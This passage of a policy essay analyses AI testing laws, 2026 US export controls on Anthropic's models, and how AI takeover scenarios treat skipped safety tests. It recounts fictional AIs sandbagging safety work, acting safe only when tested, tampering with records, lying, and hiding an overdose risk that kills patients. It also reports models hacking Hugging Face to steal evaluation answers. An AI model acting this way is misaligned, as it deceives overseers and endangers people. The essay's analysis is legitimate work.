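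Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a power missing from Ball and Frazier's list. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so in practice it had to withdraw the models worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

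The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Normally it would give notice of a new rule and invite comments, but as Lawfare, a legal publication, explains, it can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

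The legal basis was also new. Commerce treated giving someone access to a model as an export, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of the law. Mayer Brown (2026) says that if the model itself was the controlled item, this was the first time the department had controlled a model rather than its source code or weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

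According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations are a strained fit. One reason is that a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the department has said that potential access to such material does not count as releasing it. A court might also consider the tariff ruling of February 2026, in which the Supreme Court refused to find a large new power in a few general words of an old statute. But the comparison is limited because export control law is a different statute with a closer connection to foreign access.

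This was a rather aggressive form of accommodation. Officials claimed a legal power based on a wider reading of existing rules and used it before any court had approved that reading. The statute behind the regulations is not an emergency law, although for years presidents used emergency declarations to keep the same export controls in force, until Congress gave them a permanent basis in 2018. Officials could therefore act as quickly as in an emergency without declaring one.

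The restriction lasted less than three weeks. About two weeks after the original order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reports. The company restored both models on July 1. A defender of accommodation could cite this as an urgent measure that ended promptly.

### Is this licensing in practice?

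The order to Anthropic may have had a longer effect on other companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Its author, Adam Conner, works at the Center, a liberal think tank, and is a strong critic of the administration.

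Much of the argument depends on what OpenAI did next. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said of the government, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news, because the company had planned to give everyone access that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

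Conner thinks the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. Axios drew a similar conclusion before OpenAI's announcement, writing that the controls on Anthropic had effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually affect other companies.

The details of the voluntary review are also secret. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered or whether companies that followed it could share their models with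 foreign governments.

The government maintains that companies cooperate voluntarily. Trump repeated this in September, when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits, with no announced means of enforcement. Duball reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

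Conner seems mostly right about the practical effect. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. The evidence is limited to one order and one request within a few weeks, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers. Conner also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

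The arrangement also gives companies less protection than a licensing statute would. Such a statute would normally set out what a company had to prove, how long the decision could take and where the company could appeal. Under the present arrangement, an official could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, and the public might never learn why.

The same discretion would make it easy to skip a test. Suppose the four-week tests came from an informal understanding between the company and the White House. If officials heard that a rival state was two weeks from taking the lead, they could tell the company to go ahead without the test. They would need no waiver or emergency declaration and would have no breach to admit. If the framework was still secret, outsiders could not tell that anyone had skipped a test.

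Conner wants Congress to write a proper statute. It might let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override the decision. That would fit the accommodation model, with most of its usual limits. But these proposals deal with a president who blocks a model for bad reasons. A statute would need similar limits on a president who allows a model's release too early, which is the danger in the four-week case.

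### Where each rule belongs

Sorting these rules by model requires some judgment. When a statute binds a company and has no emergency exception, business as usual is the closest match, even if the legislators never thought about emergencies. No rule could belong under extra-legal measures, because that model concerns officials who act without a rule's permission.

| Rule | Test before release or use? | Whom it binds | Exception or emergency power | Closest model |
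|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | Mainly large AI developers | No emergency exception, but yields to conflicting federal contracts | Business as usual for promised tests, no rule for others |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only what the framework promises | Mainly large AI developers | No emergency exception | Same as California |
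| Illinois's SB 315 | Only what the framework promises, with yearly audits from 2028 | Mainly large AI developers | No emergency exception in the Senate's version | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, a conformity assessment | Companies that supply the systems | Temporary authorization under Article 46 | Accommodation |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Evaluation required | Their developers | No equivalent of Article 46 | Business as usual |
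| EU AI Act, exclusively military and security uses | No | Nobody | Excluded at all times | No rule |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of most autonomous weapons | US Defense Department | Waiver for urgent military need, except for legal review | Accommodation |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | US civilian agencies | Written waiver by the agency's chief AI officer | Accommodation |
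| Company frameworks | As promised | The company itself | Some allow weaker safeguards if a rival has none | Not law, but analogous to accommodation |
| Defense Production Act order, 2023 to 2025 | Companies had to report test results | Developers of the most powerful models | Wide reading of a wartime statute, used to add a check | Accommodation |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Requested, not required | Nobody | None needed | No rule on paper, pressure in practice |
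| Export controls of June 12, 2026 | No, but Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access | Anthropic | Wide reading of export law, used to stop access | Accommodation |

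## Which model AI takeover scenarios assume when testing is skipped

An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI systems with goals their makers did not intend could gain control over people. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Anyone writing a scenario has to decide who overrides a warning and by what right, so a reader can learn from it what people who study the subject take for granted. It is not evidence of what officials will do.

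The characters in the three works discussed below hardly ever have a testing law to break. This is why the works mostly show companies doing as they please or a president quietly stretching an existing power, and rarely show an official who openly breaks a testing law and answers for it.

### Four questions about a skipped test

Scenario authors rarely discuss law, and Gross did not write about AI. The classification used here is therefore new, and other readers might sort some cases differently. It depends on four questions:

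1. Did a binding rule require the test? If not, nobody broke a rule by skipping it, and none of the three models applies.
2. If there was a rule, did a lawful instrument such as a waiver, an amendment or an emergency power allow someone to skip the test? If so, this is accommodation.
3. If nothing allowed it, did the people responsible admit that they had broken the rule? If they hid or denied it, this is a concealed breach.
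4. If they admitted it, did anyone with the power to punish them judge it afterwards? If so, this is the extra-legal measures model. If not, they followed only half of it.

Under business as usual, a rule requires the test and people finish it, whatever the consequences. A search for skipped tests will never find such a case, so it is weak evidence of how often authors assume this model.

### OpenBrain before the vote

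*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself and uses them to build their successors, so the most dangerous decisions are about internal use.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has agreed to let the British government's AI testing institute see its models before deployment, but it defines deployment as external deployment only. By May 2027 it is running a powerful model called Agent-3 internally, and the British know nothing about it. The narrow reading of "use" in the four-week case works the same way. If the British knew about OpenBrain's definition, this looks like accommodation by interpretation, and if they did not, it looks more like concealment. AI 2027 does not make clear whether they knew, or whether the agreement was legally binding.

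In July OpenBrain gives a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to outside testers one week before releasing it to the public. One tester retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. OpenBrain releases it anyway, though in the scenario users cannot easily get round the model's safeguards while it runs on the company's own servers. No law prevents the release. OpenBrain's competitors are lobbying for immediate regulation, but the company has the president's support.

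The most important warning comes in September and concerns Agent-4, a model better than any human at AI research. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety work, as if the model had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. The safety team wants the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team has finished more tests. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they keep using it.

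Again no rule requires them to stop. Earlier in the story, people at OpenBrain generally think that anyone who doubts a model's safety has to prove the danger. A release gate, which would put the burden of proof on the company, is probably the most important thing the story's legal system lacks.

### One committee, two endings

In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends an existing government contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that neither Congress nor the courts can stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

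The contract gives the committee a lawful basis for helping to run OpenBrain, but the committee still has no testing rule to waive. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The committee then votes 6–4, and the story continues in two versions, depending on which side wins.

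In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use. OpenBrain says publicly that it is adding safety measures, but these are quick fixes that only make the warning signs go away. By the end of December 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to control their own future, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. The committee's decision is lawful because no law requires the tests, although the public explanation is misleading. If a law had required them, OpenBrain would have been concealing a breach.

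In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. To protect OpenBrain's lead while it rebuilds, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close five competitors' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

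This is accommodation by a broad reading of an old statute, but no court ever tests the reading. The authors say the plan is legally and politically possible only because the competitors' leaders cooperate. These leaders are the people best placed to challenge the president, but they accept token payments and do not sue because they get places in the merged project.

The merged project has some sensible internal rules. The full committee must approve changes to the document that sets out how the models should behave, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. But these rules mainly protect the members from one another, and the authors mention no test that the next model must pass.

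In April 2028, OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a model far more intelligent than any human. Other AI models have written most of its tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some researchers beg for more time but do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. So even the hopeful slowdown ending depends on overriding a warning, though the model turns out to be safe. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one, and they say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

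The vice president then wins the 2028 election easily, but the win hardly counts as ratification, which for Gross requires informed approval. Voters know that a committee controls the AI, and the opposing candidate argues that Congress should control it instead, but the vice president gives no details about the committee. The public version of Safer-4 also carries undisclosed instructions to improve people's feelings about AI.

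The threat of judgment does restrain the committee once. In March 2028 its members argue about who may use the AI as a campaign adviser and settle on equal access for both major parties. They do so partly because a member might blow the whistle, and they expect Congress, the public and the courts to react badly if the committee decides the election. This is the kind of deterrence Gross hopes for, although no law seems to forbid what they were considering.

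### Four deaths in a hospital

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. In spring 2027, executives at these companies argue about whether to release their new models. Some want to give the engineers more time to fix faults, but they lose the argument to those who say that being first brings in revenue and investment.

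A hospital network then uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in its records that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and had not reported it to the engineers.

NeuroMorph withdraws the model at once, and people protest in several states. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires companies to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for national security evaluations. Of the three works, this one comes closest to public judgment of a skipped test. But the author mentions no testing rule that NeuroMorph broke, and nobody appears to be punished. Congress changes the law for future models, as legislatures ordinarily do after an accident.

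NeuroMorph's use of the next AI model, Neuro-3, is harder to classify. The company starts using it internally over the summer, although it cannot rule out that Neuro-3 has simply become better at hiding its faults. The author writes that there is "no time for paranoia" because OpenBrain's lead is growing. Congress has passed the new law by then, but the author does not say whether it covers internal use or whether the department has evaluated Neuro-3, so NeuroMorph's use of the model may have complied with the law, broken it or fallen outside it.

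In October the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's leading model, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision. The tests take a week, and the results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The government publishes a redacted report and gives the full version to some congressional committees. The White House then has Agent-4 shut down because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", meaning it probably has goals its makers did not intend.

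Here the executive uses its power to add a test, as President Biden did in 2023, although the author does not name the legal authority for either order. In November the president decides there is no more time to deliberate and uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

The openness does not last. Three AI models eventually agree on a treaty that ends the crisis and gives two of them three quarters of outer space. The public can read about the tests, but only the highest levels of the US government know about this concession, the largest in the story. The official line is that concerns about Agent-4 were overblown.

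### Galvanic and Sable

A scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

One critic notes in *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity* that Galvanic does not appear to run any serious tests on Sable before deploying it. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the authors respond to readers who find Galvanic too careful or too careless. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge.

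*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* defends that depiction, partly by arguing that real companies are no better. It says AI companies already see plenty of warning signs and still build much larger models without knowing where the critical thresholds lie. It predicts that real blunders will come sooner than Galvanic's and be more numerous and more stupid.

This argument is about how companies behave and hardly touches on what the law requires of them. The story probably belongs with the cases in which there is no rule to break. It could instead be a concealed breach if the authors imagine Galvanic ignoring a law that applies to it, but nothing in their defence of the company's behaviour suggests this.

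### How the cases sort

| What happens | Who decides, and why | Did a law require the test? | Judged afterwards? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testers do not see Agent-3 | OpenBrain, by its definition of "deployment" | Unclear | Allies protest months later | Ambiguous |
| Agent-3-mini goes on sale after a week of outside tests | OpenBrain, in response to competitors' new models | No | No | No rule to break |
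| Agent-4 stays in use in September | OpenBrain, because the evidence is weak and DeepCent is close | No | Subpoenas and a new committee | No rule to break |
| Agent-4 stays in use after the vote (race ending) | Oversight Committee, for the same reasons | No | No | No rule to break, but a misleading explanation |
| Safer-4 goes ahead (slowdown ending) | OpenBrain, because DeepCent is close | No | Barely, in the 2028 election | No rule to break |
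| Neuro-2 goes on sale early | NeuroMorph, for revenue and investment | No | Yes, by the public and Congress | No rule to break |
| Neuro-3 goes into internal use | NeuroMorph, because OpenBrain is ahead | Perhaps | No | Ambiguous |
| Galvanic deploys Sable | Galvanic | Apparently not | Unclear | Probably no rule to break |
| Presidents move computing power between companies | The president, to stay ahead of China | Not a testing decision | Not by a court | Accommodation |

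In six of the eight testing decisions there was probably no rule to break, and the other two are ambiguous. None is a clear case of extra-legal measures, meaning open lawbreaking followed by public judgment. So the guess is right about private discretion and about the absence of this third model. It is less accurate about quiet accommodation. Presidents in these scenarios use accommodation to concentrate computing power, but never clearly to excuse skipping a test.

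Three works are too few to show what most scenarios assume, especially when two come from the same organization and share characters. An author may also have left out any mention of a testing law to keep the story short. But in *AI 2027*, the competitors' lobbying makes it fairly clear that no such law exists.

That assumption is a little out of date. *AI 2027* appeared before California required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenBrain's framework had promised more tests before internal use, its September decision might now be illegal. But California's law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, and a federal contract created the Oversight Committee.

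### What a testing law would change in the story

Suppose that the four-week statute had been in force in OpenBrain's world.

Under business as usual, OpenBrain could not have used Agent-4 until the tests were finished, and the safety team would not have had to persuade anyone. The plot would then depend on whether the tests worked. Agent-4 can tell when researchers are testing it, because the tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and it behaves well during them. In the slowdown ending, China runs American-designed tests on DeepCent's latest model and gets a reassuring result, although the model is thoroughly misaligned. A law that required only four weeks of testing would let through any model that could deceive people for that long.

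So the statute would also have to specify what happens when the results are unclear. The White House in the 2026 scenario shuts down a model if it is probably misaligned. A stricter law would keep a model out of use until there was good evidence that it was safe. That might block every advanced model for years, and pressure for an exception would build, as Gross would predict. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect even less from testing. They say they could have told a story about a much more careful company, but in it a much smarter AI escapes much later.

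Under accommodation, the Oversight Committee would be a poor body to grant a waiver, because some of its members run the company that wants one. Congress could vote instead, under Ackerman's rising majorities. If Congress split as the committee did, with 60 percent in favour of continuing, the waiver would pass in October, when it needed a simple majority, and in December, when it needed 60 percent. It would fail in February 2028, when it needed 70 percent, but in the race ending people have lost control by then.

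Ackerman's two-month steps are much too long for Agent-4, which achieves about a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. A vote every week or two would fit the story better, if Congress could manage it. The two AI Futures Project scenarios seem to differ on whether it could. Congress is too slow to matter in the first, but in the second it passes a major law within weeks of the hospital deaths, perhaps because it had already debated the bill for a long time.

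Under the extra-legal measures model, the president would announce in October that Agent-4 was staying in use even though the law forbade it, publish the memo and ask for approval. The public might well refuse, because OpenBrain is already deeply unpopular and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. If just two committee members had changed sides, the race ending would have become the slowdown ending, and the authors attribute the slowdown vote partly to public pressure. An honest announcement might therefore have changed the result, whereas the story about new safety measures reduced that pressure.

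The president would also have to give reasons, and one looks weak. In October, the people who want to continue dismiss a last-minute treaty with China as extreme and unlikely, even though China had approached American diplomats about arms control in August, without success. Investigators would want to know why nobody followed up.

### If nobody is left to judge

Gross's model works only if there is still a public that can judge the officials. In the race ending, the public has less than three months to do this, between the vote in October and the end of December. Of the British, American and South Korean institutions that judged real emergency measures afterwards, only South Korea's National Assembly acted quickly enough to meet that deadline.

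An official might foresee this. In the earlier calculation, B was the benefit of breaking the law, C the cost even with approval, r the chance of approval and S the sanction without it. Now let q be the chance that a public able to judge still exists when the time comes. The official acts if

B > C + q(1 − r)S.

With the same numbers as before (B at 10, C at 1, S at 20 and r at 0.4), the expected cost is 13 if the public will certainly still be there, so the official refrains. If q is 0.25, the expected cost is 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 20 = 4, so the official acts. The expected cost equals B when q is 0.75. If q is below 0.45, the official would act even if a public that was still there would be certain to condemn the act, because the public would probably not be there.

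One objection is that an official who thinks the untested model will probably destroy the country's institutions has a much better reason to stop than fear of prosecution. Let L be what the official personally loses if those institutions fall. The official's expected loss is then C + q(1 − r)S + (1 − q)L. If L is 20, no worse than the sanction, the expected loss at q = 0.25 is 1 + 3 + 15 = 19, and the official refrains again.

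So a low q is mainly a problem with two kinds of official. The first expects to do well when nobody can judge. In the slowdown ending, for example, a few people in the merged project fantasize about taking over the world by giving the AI a secret loyalty to themselves. L is negative for them because they would gain from the collapse of public control. The second believes the institutions will fall anyway, for instance because China will win. This official expects to suffer L with or without the test, so L doesn't affect the decision, and only the weakened threat of punishment discourages skipping the test.

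An official who sincerely thinks the warning is a false alarm is easier to deter than one who believes it, because the first expects the public to be around afterwards to judge the decision. The threat of judgment therefore works least well on officials who believe the warning and skip testing anyway, and the public has most reason to fear those officials.

A catastrophe that ends the public's ability to judge also distorts the record the public learns from, because people can only look back on skipped tests that did not cause one. Suppose each skipped test has a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe. After ten skipped tests, there is still about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) that none has happened, and the public would then see ten successes out of ten. It would probably become more forgiving of skipped tests, even though the eleventh test would be as important as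 the first.

Something similar happens in the race ending. By 2028 the people who warned about AI have become a joke because the disasters they predicted have not happened, and in 2029 trust grows with every uneventful week. A run of good outcomes therefore doesn't reliably show whether officials were right to skip the tests.

### Most skipped tests can be judged

Most skipped tests presumably cause no harm, or harm that a country can investigate and punish. The hospital deaths in the 2026 scenario are an example of the second, because they happened in public and Congress responded within weeks. The author argues that releasing powerful models probably reduces the risk of losing control of them, because people see what the models can do and demand more safety work. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 in secret, so the public can't react this way until somebody leaks a memo.

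Everyone could also still respond after the real hack of Hugging Face in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation to steal the answers. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement. Courts can still decide who was responsible. The parallel is only partial, because the intrusion happened during a test.

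If the chance of a catastrophe that ends public judgment is 1 percent, then q is 0.99 and the expected cost in the calculation falls only from 13 to 12.88, so Gross's deterrent is almost as strong as before. The problem is therefore limited to the few tests that look for irreversible harm, and a statute could forbid waiving those. Judgment afterwards should be enough for a test of whether a model gives sound tax advice.

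Officials have to know beforehand which kind of test they are skipping, which is difficult because only more testing could show whether the harm would be reversible. In both AI Futures Project scenarios, the people who want to continue with Agent-4 can say that nobody has proved it dangerous.

### The risk of waiting

Delay can be dangerous too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the companies as choosing between falling behind and losing control. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. The same fear drives the plot of *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, summarizes the story as an arms race in which two countries cut corners on safety despite public objections.

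Waiting has a real downside even in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain loses its lead within two months of the vote and regains it only because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. A country without that advantage might not catch up. A defender of skipping the test can fairly count avoiding this downside as part of the benefit of acting, so B may be much larger than 10.

But the value of finishing first depends on whether the winner controls its model. In the 2026 scenario, the White House reasons before shutting down Agent-4 that if America races ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI wins and neither country does. An official who skips the test to stay ahead therefore gives up the information needed to judge whether the lead is worth anything.

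It also depends on whether the rival would refuse to wait. In October 2027, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. In November, in the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. OpenBrain has now used both a narrow lead and a wider one as a reason to go on. If every state of the race justifies skipping the test, the race is probably not the real reason for skipping it.

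Some of the people closest to the real race now want to slow it down. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports this and disputes the common objection that America has to race because it couldn't check whether China had slowed down. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". The AI Futures Project itself now proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

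This weakens the assumption, common to the scenarios and the four-week case, that the rival's speed is fixed, though it doesn't show that China would agree or keep its word. Officials who want to skip two weeks of tests because a rival is two weeks from taking the lead should at least have to say whether anyone has asked the rival to wait.
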